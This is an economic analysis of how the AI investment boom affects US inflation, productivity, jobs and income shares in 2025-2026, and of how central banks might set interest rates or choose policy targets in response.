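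China's experience is a warning about AI because its productive factories did not generate enough demand at home. Household consumption is only about 40% of China's GDP, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. Foreign buyers took much of the extra output, which kept factories busy and growth near 5%, and China's trade surplus in goods reached a record of about $1.2 trillion in 2025. If AI increased output faster than household spending in every large economy at once, they could not all make up the difference by exporting more.

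## What the data of 2025 and 2026 show

The United States in late 2026 is not close to a deflationary slump. Inflation is almost twice the Fed's target, output is growing quickly and unemployment is low. But hiring has stalled and workers' share of income is at a record low. Both would make the economy more vulnerable if the AI investment boom ended.

### Prices

The Fed's preferred price index rose by 3.8% in the year to October, and energy was only part of the reason. Core prices, which leave out food and energy, rose by 3.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). Xinhua reports that the core rate was 3.1% in September.

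The better-known consumer price index (CPI) rose by 0.4% from September to October 2026. The government could not publish an annual rate because a shutdown had stopped it from collecting prices in October 2025. Riccardo Trezzi, a former Fed economist quoted in *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (Rugaber, 2026), estimates the annual rate at 4%, or 2.8% without food and energy.

Energy matters more for the CPI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) shows that the index rose 3.4% in the year to August, but only 2.4% without food and energy. Energy prices rose 16.3%, which explains nearly all of the difference. By October, petrol cost over 37% more than a year earlier, and air fares and delivery charges were rising too. Tariffs and the conflict with Iran had also disrupted supplies.

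AI pushes prices up mainly through the demand for chips. Data centres need so much memory that some memory prices have risen more than tenfold since early 2025, according to a July Goldman Sachs analysis described in 杨's *AI加剧美国通胀？*. Apple, Microsoft, Dell and other manufacturers announced price rises of up to 25%. Computers had been getting cheaper for years, but their prices rose by nearly 10% in the year to September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) reports that computer and peripheral prices rose at an annual rate of 25% in the three months to October.

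Computers are a small part of household spending, so the effect on average prices is modest. In October, Goldman estimated that AI was adding about 0.45 percentage points to core inflation. 金十数据's *AI投资热潮正给通胀加压* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Source of pressure | Points added to core inflation |
|---|---|
| Software and accessories | about 0.20 |
| Computers and other consumer electronics | about 0.15 |
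| Electricity | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Industrial metals | about 0.05 |

Goldman thinks most of the effect from software and accessories is a measurement error. The official price index for that category follows memory prices closely, so it probably overstates what households pay for software. Only about half of the 0.45 points is real, according to 智通财经's *高盛：AI需求对美国通胀影响属有意义但温和 料接近高峰估明年回落* (2026). Even without the full 0.45 points, core inflation would have been nearly 3%, so the AI build-out is a minor cause of US inflation. In July, Goldman expected memory prices to add even less in the euro area, Britain, Canada and similar economies, about 0.05 points at their peak, because these products have a smaller weight in the price index there.

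Goldman expects AI to add 0.5 percentage points to core inflation at the end of 2026 and 0.1 points a year later. This contribution can shrink even if chips don't get cheaper. If the price of a laptop rises from $1,000 to $1,200 in one year and then stays there, it adds to inflation only in the first year. Core inflation could therefore drop by 0.4 points in 2027 even if AI had not lowered any production costs.

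### The investment boom

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that spending on data centres, the equipment inside them and factories for computer hardware has reached 0.8% of GDP in the United States and more than 1% in Australia. Citadel Securities put US spending on AI infrastructure higher, at about 2% of GDP, partly because it used a different definition.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $200 billion on capital investment in 2024 and may spend close to $1 trillion by 2027, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). For comparison, total US private investment is about $5.5 trillion a year.

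Total private investment has nevertheless stayed at roughly the same share of GDP since 2018, because housing's share has fallen. High interest rates have discouraged home building, and data centres raise the cost of construction materials and may attract money that would otherwise go into housing. AI has therefore changed the mix of US investment more than the total, and the boom adds less to total demand than one would expect from the technology companies' budgets.

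Aldasoro and colleagues find no such offset in their international data. They use an AI preparedness index, which measures how well placed a country was in 2023 to adopt and benefit from AI. Since late 2023, business investment has grown faster in countries that score high on the index. Total investment is also a larger share of GDP in those countries, so they conclude that AI has not displaced housing or public investment.

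The American evidence is more convincing for the United States than comparisons between countries, because it follows one economy over time. Countries that were well prepared for AI may have invested more before the boom began, so their higher investment does not show that AI left other projects unharmed.

Some of the spending also pays for higher prices instead of more equipment. Aldasoro and colleagues find that price increases account for much of the growth in exports of AI-related goods. Countries that import the equipment pay more for it, and the income goes to chip exporters such as South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, often to very few firms. Five companies earned 43% of South Korea's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier.

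AI firms used to pay for most of their investment out of profits. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, found that this was still broadly true at the end of 2025. US companies as a whole could cover their investment from current cash flow, although the institute had seen reports that AI firms were taking on more debt and making less transparent deals.

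Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI firms had clearly shifted towards debt. These firms accounted for about 8% of the bonds that non-financial companies issued in 2025, twice their share in 2023. They also owed $200 billion to private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system and the public bond market. That was 8% of all private credit, up from less than 2% in 2016.

The boom also supports spending by making shareholders richer. AI firms' share of US stock market value rose from 24% in 2022 to 40% in 2025. American households own about $40 trillion of shares, and EPI uses the standard estimate that they spend about 2 cents more for each extra dollar of stock market wealth. A 10% rise in share prices would therefore add about $80 billion to consumption, or roughly a quarter of a percent of GDP.

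### Productivity

Productivity (output per hour) in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, revised the figure up from 3.6%. Unit labour costs fell at an annual rate of 2.0% in the same quarter. Over the full year, productivity rose by 2.4% and unit labour costs by 1.8%.

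An annual rate assumes that one quarter's growth continues for a year, so the actual increase in the quarter was about 1.2%. Statisticians revised their estimate by 1.3 points in about a month, mainly because they found that firms had produced more than they first thought, and such a large revision is a reason for caution.

Since the end of 2019, U.S. productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. So far, productivity growth has only returned to about its average since 1947, which is 2.2% a year, after an unusually weak decade.

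Some of the improvement in productivity growth came before generative AI was widely used. If productivity has grown by 2.5% a year since 2023, as the Chicago Fed estimates, it must have grown by about 2% a year in the three years before that. Few firms used generative AI then, so it can't explain most of the rise from 1.5% to 2%. It may explain some of the further rise to 2.5%, but other causes could have produced that too.

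Matthew Martin of the consultancy Oxford Economics offers two other causes of the productivity growth in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026). Businesses have invested heavily in equipment and research, and people who found better jobs after the pandemic have stayed long enough to become good at them. The first cause overlaps with AI because some of the new equipment is used to run AI.

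The business cycle probably also raised productivity growth in the third quarter. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours worked did not change. When orders pick up quickly, firms often get more work out of their existing staff before hiring, and productivity growth slows again once they do hire.

Differences between sectors add to the uncertainty. In manufacturing, productivity fell 0.1% over the year and unit labour costs rose 5.2%. Among companies outside finance, productivity rose 5.0%, more than twice the rate for all non-farm businesses. AI could be raising output mostly in office work, but a gap that large may also be partly statistical noise.

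Aldasoro and colleagues found that countries better prepared for AI in 2023 had faster productivity growth over the next two years. This doesn't establish that AI caused the faster growth, because well-prepared countries also tend to have skilled workers and good digital networks, which can raise productivity without AI. The median estimate in their survey of the research is that AI will add 0.5 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Most such estimates rest on assumptions about adoption, so they are closer to forecasts than to measurements of AI's effects so far.

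### Jobs

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The government also lowered its job figures for the previous two months by 78,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). October had looked strong at first, when Cameron noted 165,000 new jobs.

The unemployment rate still fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Over the past year the labour force has shrunk by a million. If all those people were still looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6%. Many of them have probably retired or left the country, so 4.6% is an upper limit on the rate with hidden unemployment included.

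Economists disagree about whether the problem is a lack of workers or a lack of jobs. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong", because nearly everyone who wants a job already has one. But hourly wages rose by only 3% over the year, less than prices did. Pay should rise quickly when employers compete for scarce workers, so the slow growth suggests that demand for workers is weak as well.

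AI is unlikely to be the main cause of November's job losses. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transport and warehousing lost 13,000, and software can't easily do most of that work. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs, helped by AI investment.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 above trend, so the build-out may have created more jobs than companies said they had cut because of AI. Many of the construction jobs would disappear when building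 slowed.

Company announcements are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. Executives may blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales, and a firm that uses AI instead of replacing workers who leave has no layoffs to announce.

That second possibility is most worrying for people starting their careers. In August 2026, Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

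This does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second. Employment in exposed jobs is then 90, 18% below the 110 in other jobs, although everyone is still working. The gap is good evidence that demand for young workers has shifted between occupations, but much weaker evidence that total employment has fallen.

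Studies from other countries found weaker evidence that AI has reduced employment among young people. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France saw no clear fall in the number employed (*Generative AI*, 2026). Both could be true if fewer people left their jobs or if firms used more temporary contracts. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*).

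Aldasoro and colleagues found warning signs in broader data. Between 2023 and 2025, the unemployment rate rose by an average of 0.75 percentage points in countries well prepared for AI and stayed flat in the others. Over two years, US employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in the industries most exposed to AI than in the least exposed.

Both comparisons use exposure to AI or preparedness for it because good data on actual use are scarce. For American industries, exposure means the share of employees who are data scientists. Industries with many data scientists, such as technology and finance, also hired heavily during the pandemic and are sensitive to interest rates, so they might have grown slowly even without AI. Similarly, the countries that score highest on preparedness are mostly rich and have other reasons for slower hiring. The results are consistent with AI having a small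 effect on jobs but can't establish that it does.

### Pay, profits and spending

The most troubling figure in the recent data is workers' share of income, which in US businesses outside farming was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. At non-financial corporations, labour cost per unit of output fell by 0.8% over the year while profit per unit rose by 18.7%. As a group, these companies did not pass their lower labour costs on to customers through lower prices. Some of the profits probably came from high oil and chip prices, which have little to do with AI replacing workers.

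The fall in the labour share is also recent enough that it could reverse. EPI found that profits' share of corporate income rose by about 5 percentage points between 2019 and 2023, when firms could easily raise prices, and that workers had regained 2 points by the end of 2025. AI adoption was speeding up in 2024 and 2025, so it does not always move income from workers to owners.

Whether workers are better off depends on the measure of pay. Average hourly wages grew by 3% in the year to November, while prices rose by about 3.7%, so the average wage bought slightly less. Hourly compensation, which includes benefits and bonuses, rose by 4.2% in the year to the third quarter, or by 0.7% after inflation. After inflation, both measures grew much less than productivity, which rose by 2.4%. Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at the insurer Nationwide, told Marketplace that workers and businesses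 could both gain if inflation slowed and productivity kept growing.

Consumers were still driving growth in the third quarter, but their spending after inflation barely changed in October. Household income after tax and inflation rose by 0.5% that month, partly because of one-time Medicare rebates. One month is weak evidence, especially when people have just received an unusual payment.

The saving rate shows no sign yet that fear of AI is making households spend less. They saved 4.1% of their after-tax income in October, a low rate compared with the 2010s. Widespread precautionary saving, as in Citrini's scenario, should raise this rate.

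Total consumption can grow even while most households cut back. Suppose the richest fifth account for 40% of consumption and raise their spending by 6% because their shares have gained value. If everyone else spends 1% less, total consumption still grows by 1.8%. The saving rate could also stay low even while most families were becoming more careful. Data on spending by income group would show this better than totals do.

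### If AI investment collapses

A collapse in AI investment could cause a slump even if AI had not replaced many workers. In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which meant trouble at one company could spread more easily. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. Share prices had recently fallen but still looked high on some measures, and they depended on AI earning the profits investors expected.

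Fed chair Kevin Warsh, who is usually optimistic about AI, described a similar risk that month. He warned that disappointing returns could bring down share prices, slow the economy and raise unemployment (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*).

EPI's figures allow a rough estimate of the damage. If share prices fell by about a quarter, households would lose $10 trillion and might cut their spending by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. If firms also halved their AI investment, demand for American output would fall by nearly another 0.3% of GDP, assuming that investment is 0.8% of GDP and a third of it goes on imports. The total loss would be about 0.9% of GDP, or 1.3% if AI investment is 2% of GDP. Layoffs would add to this as construction workers and others cut their spending.

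A loss of that size could push an already weak economy into recession, but it is much smaller than the shock of 2008. EPI points out that American households lost about twice as much wealth then, relative to the size of the economy. Half of that loss was on housing, where each dollar lost reduces consumption at least twice as much as a dollar lost on shares.

Debt could make the outcome worse. When technology shares crashed in 2000, the losses fell mainly on shareholders, and few lenders got into trouble. In 2008, unpaid mortgages brought down one lender after another. EPI thought the AI boom looked more like the 2000 crash, because profits were paying for most of it. That is less reassuring now that AI firms are borrowing more, although they still borrow far less than American homeowners did before 2008.

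Housing could soften the downturn if the end of the boom brought interest rates down. People might then build some of the homes that high rates have delayed, much as a housing boom supported the recovery after 2001. This would be the reverse of the offset that the Minneapolis Fed describes.

The data centres would still exist after a crash, and computing power would probably become cheaper. Productivity could therefore keep rising while demand was weak, as it did in 2002 and 2003. EPI notes that AI could greatly raise productivity without being very profitable for the companies that sell it. Customers would gain from that in the long run, but share prices would fall first.

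### Signs of demand-led deflation

No single figure can show that weak demand is pulling prices down, so the table compares the latest US readings with changes that would be worrying if several happened together. The thresholds for these changes are rough.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Worrying change |
|---|---|---|
| Core inflation | 3.3% and rising | Below 1%, with most prices slowing |
| Nominal GDP growth | about 6% a year | Below 3% |
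| Unemployment | 4.0% | Up by a point or more within a year |
| Wage growth | 3.0% | Below 2% and slowing |
| Saving rate | 4.1% | Rising while real incomes stagnate |
| Labour share | 52.7% | Still falling while investment falls |
| Private investment | Flat share of GDP | Less AI spending and no housing recovery |

The figure for nominal GDP is an approximation, which adds last year's 2.6% growth in business output to consumer price inflation of about 3.5%.

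Unemployment and nominal GDP are the most useful indicators for telling the two kinds of deflation apart. If core inflation fell to 1% while unemployment stayed near 4% and nominal GDP grew by 5%, cheaper production would be the likely cause. If nominal GDP grew by only 2% and unemployment rose, weak demand would be much more likely, even if productivity was growing fast. The unemployment rate can mislead when people stop looking for work, as many did in November, so the share of adults with a job is a useful check.

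Which prices are slowing also helps distinguish growing supply from weak demand. If only electronics and software get cheaper, supply is probably improving in those industries, or a chip shortage is ending. Weak demand would also slow increases in rents and in the prices of restaurant meals and haircuts, which AI does little to make cheaper. A fall in expected inflation to well below 2% would be another warning, because it would raise real interest rates.

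## How central banks could respond

Central banks have to set interest rates now, although AI's largest productivity gains may be years away. The Fed's rate was between 3.75% and 4.00% before its meeting of 8 and 9 December 2026. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed seen sticking to rate hike next week* that traders expected a quarter-point rise at that meeting and two more in 2027. The Fed is therefore raising rates even though its chair believes that AI will eventually bring inflation down.

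### The dispute over AI and interest rates

Kevin Warsh argued for lower interest rates before he became Fed chair in May 2026. In a late 2025 newspaper article, he called AI a "significant disinflationary force", according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). On this view, if firms can produce more with the same resources, the economy can grow faster without causing inflation, and the Fed can cut its rate.

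GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed pick faces skepticism over AI-driven growth* (2026) describes a survey of 45 academic economists, 58% of whom thought AI would change inflation by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Only 13% expected it to lower inflation by more than that, while 28% expected it to raise inflation.

Since taking office, Warsh has talked more about the period before the gains arrive. In October, he told a conference in Bangkok that AI spending was a shock raising demand before supply, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). A month earlier, the Fed had raised its rate for the first time since 2023.

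Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, describes the same order of events. He said the AI build-out is now pushing up demand and inflation, but gave no date for the productivity gains that might later lower prices (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

A rate rise takes a year or more to have its full effect on inflation, so the timing of AI's productivity gains matters. If AI lowers inflation within that time, a rise now would weaken spending when inflation was already falling. If the gains take five years, waiting for them instead of raising rates would mean years of high inflation. In *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, Levin (2026) calls Warsh's view a long-run bet. Alberto Musalem of the St. Louis Fed does not want to base policy on the hope of higher productivity.

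Jefferson also argues, Rugaber reports, that if AI raises productivity growth permanently, firms will want to borrow more to invest, and interest rates may have to be higher. That would limit rate cuts even if Warsh is right about inflation. In the earlier example, an extra point of growth put r* at 2.4%. With inflation back at 2%, the Fed's normal rate would then be 4.4%, higher than its rate in November 2026, so a successful AI boom could end with normal inflation and no rate cuts.

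Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, is less sure that r* would stay high. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026), she suggests that AI investment may have raised r* for now, but that r* could fall again once the productivity gains arrive, or if a larger share of income goes to well-off households.

If r* has already risen, the Fed can support an AI boom without cutting rates. Isabel Schnabel, a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, points out in *Navigating inflation and employment in an era of supply shocks and AI* (2026) that an unchanged policy rate becomes more stimulating when r* rises, unless inflation falls just as fast. She also expects AI to push inflation up more than down in the short run.

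On 16 November 2026, Warsh described three scenarios that Fed staff had begun to study. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes all three:

| Scenario | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and owners share the gains | Persistently above its long-run average | Close to full employment |
| Machines displace many workers | Above its long-run average | Higher than at full employment |
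| AI disappoints investors | A slowdown, then a recovery without productivity gains | A more notable rise |

Warsh did not discuss inflation in the speech. He warned that an outcome not on the list would probably prove the most accurate (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*).

Each scenario would require a different policy. If the gains were widely shared, the neutral interest rate (r*) would probably rise, so the Fed would keep rates near their present level or raise them. If AI's productivity gains disappointed, the Fed would need to cut rates, perhaps by a lot. Widespread job displacement would be the hardest case because the Fed would have to judge whether unemployment came from weak spending or from a mismatch between workers' skills and the available jobs.

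### Two unknowns in one rule

A Taylor rule shows why officials who agree on the data can still disagree about rates. In its original form, the rule is:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5x

Here i is the central bank's rate, π is the inflation rate, and x is the output gap in percent. An AI boom could raise both potential output and r* above officials' estimates at the same time. If potential output is 2% higher than they think, x is 2 points lower and the right interest rate is 1 point lower. If r* is 1 point higher than they think, the right rate is 1 point higher.

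With core inflation at 3.3%, the rule gives these results:

| Assumption | Output gap | r* | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI yet | 0% | 1% | 4.95% |
| Potential output is 2% higher | −2% | 1% | 3.95% |
| r* is 1 point higher | 0% | 2% | 5.95% |
| Both are higher | −2% | 2% | 4.95% |

The Fed's rate before the December meeting was close to the second result. That does not prove the Fed was counting on extra capacity from AI. It may have expected the effects of tariffs and chip prices to fade, or been raising its rate gradually. But this rule supports a rate below 4% only if potential output is unusually high, r* is below 1%, or 3.3% overstates lasting inflation.

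A central bank that never recognised a productivity boom would set rates too low at first and too high later. Suppose productivity growth rises by 1 point without the bank noticing, spending keeps pace, and r* rises by 1 point. At first the bank's rate is 1 point too low because it has missed the rise in r*. But it also underestimates potential output by another 1% each year, so it thinks the economy is increasingly overheating, which adds half a point a year to the rate the rule gives. The two errors cancel out after two years, and after four the rate is 1 point too high.

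A central bank could set its interest rate without estimating r* or potential output. The economists Athanasios Orphanides and John Williams proposed rules under which the bank adjusts its rate in steps from the current level, raising it when inflation is above target and lowering it when unemployment is rising. Such a rule prevents wrong estimates of r* and potential output from causing large, lasting policy mistakes. But if AI displaced workers while demand was strong, the bank would cut its rate in response to unemployment that lower rates could not reduce.

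### The lessons of 1996 and the 1970s

Warsh often cites Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006. In 1996 unemployment was low, wages were rising faster, and standard models suggested that the Fed should raise its rate. Greenspan persuaded his colleagues to wait, because he thought computers were making firms more productive than official figures showed.

Mary Daly, now president of the San Francisco Fed, worked there at the time, and her speech in *The AI Moment?* (2026) describes the evidence behind Greenspan's judgement. Retailers used software to keep less stock in warehouses, and haulage firms used satellite positioning to avoid driving empty lorries. Bank staff who visited factories found managers redesigning production around computers, much as an earlier generation had rebuilt factories around electric motors.

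Greenspan also had a statistical reason for his doubts. When the Fed economists Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman broke the productivity figures down by industry, they found that the official data implied productivity had been falling for years in many service industries. That was hard to believe, because businesses in those industries were investing heavily and making good profits.

Greenspan was right about productivity, but his decision only weakly supports cutting rates in 2026. The Fed's rate was then about 5% and inflation was between 2% and 3%, according to Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates*, so the real rate was between 2% and 3%. In late 2026 it is probably below 1%. Michael Pearce, an economist quoted there, says the productivity boom helped the Fed avoid rate rises but "wasn't an argument for cutting rates into accommodative territory".

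Greenspan was also lucky. Daly notes that deregulation, global trade and stable food and energy prices helped the 1990s economy. Energy prices and tariffs are now pushing inflation up.

Schnabel gives two further reasons for caution. People's inflation expectations are more fragile after the price rises of recent years, so a mistake would do more damage. She also says productivity data already showed an acceleration by the mid-1990s, so the Fed was not acting on purely hypothetical gains. This second reason is weaker because it relies partly on later revisions to the data. The figures Greenspan had at the time showed productivity slowing, and he was right to distrust them.

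In the 1970s, officials made the opposite mistake and kept overestimating potential output. Productivity growth had slowed sharply around 1973, but they took years to recognise it. Orphanides, then a Fed economist, reconstructed the estimates that policymakers had used and found they had thought output was far below potential when the true gap was much smaller. If an estimate of the gap is 6 points too low, a Taylor rule gives an interest rate that is 3 points too low. He found that following the rule with the figures available at the time would not have prevented that decade's inflation.

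Consumer price inflation rose above 14% in 1980. The Fed under Paul Volcker then raised its rate to almost 20%, and unemployment passed 10% in 1982.

Bad estimates may be only part of the explanation. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler found that before 1979 the Fed typically raised its rate by less than the increase in expected inflation, so real rates fell when they should have risen. Orphanides disputed this because the Fed's response looks stronger when measured against the forecasts officials had at the time.

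In 2026, the danger of the 1970s seems closer. Inflation is well above target, and Warsh himself says that productivity growth "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside". Daly agrees that the gains are not yet exceptional. In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum* (Daly, 2026), she describes a growth boom driven by technology and compares productivity over more than a century. Electrification and the internet both produced long surges, but electrification's was larger, and AI does not yet match it.

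Greenspan's example will matter more if AI lowers costs widely before official statistics show it. Daly recommends looking at individual firms and industries, since national totals may reflect the change too late. A central bank could check whether firms are reorganising their work or only using AI to speed up old routines, and whether their unit costs are falling. Falling unit costs would be better evidence of extra supply than high AI spending.

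### Which target suits a fast supply shock?

Even a central bank that knew potential output exactly would have to decide how much of a productivity surge should appear as lower prices. Suppose AI raises output by 5% a year while the number of workers and labour's share of income stay the same. Average pay then grows at the same rate as total spending. The central bank's target determines the split between higher money incomes and lower prices:

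| Target | Prices | Spending and pay | Interest rate if r* is 6% | Interest rate if r* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% inflation | +2% | +7% | 8% | 3% |
| 4% growth in nominal GDP | −1% | +4% | 5% | 0% |
| Prices fall with productivity | −5% | 0% | 1% | −4% |

Workers can buy 5% more each year in all three cases. The simple New Keynesian model gives an r* of 6% if impatience is 1%, σ is 1 and everyone expects to share in the growth. An r* of 1% is closer to what would happen if the gains went to people who save them. The deflationary targets would then be much riskier, because the central bank cannot cut its rate to −4%.

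The Fed and the ECB currently have **a 2% inflation target**. Keeping it would make existing loans no harder to repay, because borrowers' incomes would grow at least as fast as they expected. It would also leave the most room for rate cuts. But the central bank would have to raise spending growth from perhaps 4% to 7% when the productivity surge began, which could be difficult if people were slow to spend their gains.

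Uneven productivity gains would complicate the inflation target. In the earlier example, services that made up a tenth of household spending became 20% cheaper in a year. To keep average inflation at 2%, all other prices would have to rise by 4.4%. Households that buy few of the cheaper services would face high inflation even though the central bank had met its target.

Rapid spending growth could also raise profits before wages catch up. If pay grows by only 3.5% in the first year, a labour share of 60% drops to 58% when spending grows by 7%, but only to 59.7% when spending grows by 4%. The economist George Selgin argues that such temporary profits encourage too much borrowing and investment. During the credit boom of the 1920s, stable prices hid these excesses.

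**Average inflation and price-level targets** require the central bank to make up for its misses. Suppose the surge takes the bank by surprise, so spending grows by only 5% in the first year and inflation is zero. Under an ordinary inflation target, the bank would ignore the miss and aim for 2% in the second year. Under a price-level target that rises by 2% a year, it would aim for 4%, and spending would have to grow by 9%. A 2% target for average inflation over four years would spread the catch-up over the remaining three, with inflation of about 2.7% in each.

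The promise to make up for past shortfalls in inflation is useful in a slump because it lowers the real interest rate. But if prices fell because productivity rose unexpectedly, the central bank would have to overheat the economy to reverse a fall that may have done no harm.

The approach has also lost support since 2021. In 2020 the Fed adopted a version in which it would make up for inflation that was too low but not too high, and it dropped the policy in 2025. If it had promised to correct misses in both directions, it would now have to keep inflation below 2% for years. Schnabel notes that the ECB, too, no longer emphasises its willingness to let inflation run above target.

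**A nominal GDP target** does not require the central bank to estimate potential output. If the target is 4% growth in spending, prices fall by 1% when AI raises output growth to 5% and rise by 3% when AI disappoints and output grows by only 1%. The bank can keep the same target in both cases, and borrowers as a group can still repay their debts because their combined money income grows as expected.

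Such a target would also suit the order of events in this boom fairly well. US nominal GDP is growing by about 6% a year in late 2026, so a central bank aiming for 4% would tighten policy now and could let prices fall later, when the productivity gains arrive.

Critics of nominal GDP targets point out that statisticians publish GDP only once a quarter and revise it often. People also understand inflation better than nominal GDP, so they might not know what prices to expect. Someone also has to choose the target growth rate. If AI raised real growth to 5% permanently, a 4% target would mean permanent deflation of about 1% a year, and the nominal interest rate would be zero if r* were 1%. The government could raise the target to 7%, but frequent changes would make it less credible.

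**Letting prices fall with productivity** is Selgin's own proposal, which he calls a productivity norm. Firms whose costs fall can cut their prices, and firms whose costs do not change can leave theirs alone. Fewer firms have to change prices than under a 2% target, which requires price increases in every industry that AI does not improve.

Selgin also considers a milder version based on total factor productivity (TFP), which leaves out gains from having more equipment. If TFP accounts for 3.5 points of the 5% growth, prices fall by 3.5% a year and pay rises by 1.5%.

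Existing debts are the greatest difficulty. Suppose someone earning $60,000 takes out a 30-year mortgage, expecting pay rises of 4% a year. They would expect to earn about $88,800 after ten years, but under the strict version the average worker would still earn $60,000. Lower prices would reduce their shopping bills but not their monthly mortgage payment. New loans could carry lower interest rates to allow for falling prices, so a slow, well-announced change would do less harm than a sudden one. Workers in declining occupations would also need outright pay cuts to keep their jobs.

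In practice, these targets differ less than the table suggests. Schnabel says that small, temporary deviations from 2% in either direction matter little as long as people still expect inflation to return to target. A central bank could therefore let a productivity surge lower inflation to 1% for a year or two if unemployment stayed low. For a modest surge, this would bring much of the benefit of a nominal GDP target without a new policy framework. The approach would be much harder to sustain through years of 5% growth, since Japan's experience suggests that people can come to expect near-zero inflation.

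### If spending collapses

A shortage of demand is easier to identify when inflation and employment fall together. The Fed could then cut its interest rate from 3.75%–4.00% to 0%–0.25%, the range it used after the 2008 crisis and in the pandemic. That cut of 3.75 points would be smaller than the cuts of about 5 points it made in each of the downturns that began in 2001 and 2007.

The three rises that traders expected by the end of 2027 would give the Fed 0.75 percentage points more room to cut rates. But gaining room is not a good reason to raise rates, because if a rise weakened the economy, the Fed would soon have to cut them again. Lasting room comes from a higher r* or a higher inflation target. If the Fed raised its target from 2% to 3% and people believed it, its normal rate would be a percentage point higher. Inflation would also be permanently higher, which few voters want.

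How far the Fed would need to cut interest rates depends on how severe the slump is. With inflation at 1%, output 4% below potential and the neutral real interest rate (r*) at 1%, the Taylor rule gives a policy rate of −0.5%, slightly lower than the Fed could set. With inflation at zero, output 6% below potential and r* at zero, it gives −4%. The Fed would have to provide the remaining stimulus by other means.

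Buying bonds raises their prices, which lowers long-term interest rates. These rates matter more than the Fed's own rate for mortgages and many business loans. The sellers also put some of the money into shares and corporate bonds. Research on the Fed's purchases after 2008 suggested that $600 billion, then about 4% of GDP, lowered the ten-year yield by roughly 0.2 percentage points. The same share of GDP today would be about $1.2 trillion. If the effect stayed proportional, lowering the yield by a full point would take around $6 trillion.

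Higher share prices would be especially helpful if the slump began with a crash in AI shares. But most of the gains would go to people with large shareholdings, who spend only a few cents of each extra dollar.

A central bank can also promise to keep its rate low for longer, which economists call forward guidance. The ten-year yield depends largely on the average short-term rate investors expect over the decade. If the Fed convinced investors that its rate would be zero in the third and fourth years, instead of the 3% they had expected, the yield would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. The promise is hardest to believe when investors expect AI to bring fast growth, because the Fed would then be tempted to raise its rate as soon as the economy recovered. Japan's early exits from zero rates show how such doubts can arise.

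In 2020 Ben Bernanke estimated that bond purchases and forward guidance together could do about as much as 3 extra percentage points of rate cuts. With the 3.75 points available from ordinary cuts, that would be enough for most recessions. His estimate assumed a normal interest rate of 2% to 3%, so it is less reliable if r* falls much below zero. The Bank of Japan's experience with these tools was also less encouraging.

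Negative interest rates would help less. The ECB cut its rate to −0.5% and the Swiss National Bank to −0.75% without causing a general rush into cash. But banks hesitate to charge ordinary savers, so their profits shrink if rates go much lower. The Fed has never used negative rates, and lawyers have questioned whether it is legally allowed to charge banks on their reserves.

The most direct remedy is a money-financed transfer, in which the government sends payments to households and the central bank creates the money to cover them. Milton Friedman compared the idea to dropping cash from a helicopter. Such transfers work even when nobody wants to borrow, and they can reach people who spend a large share of any extra income.

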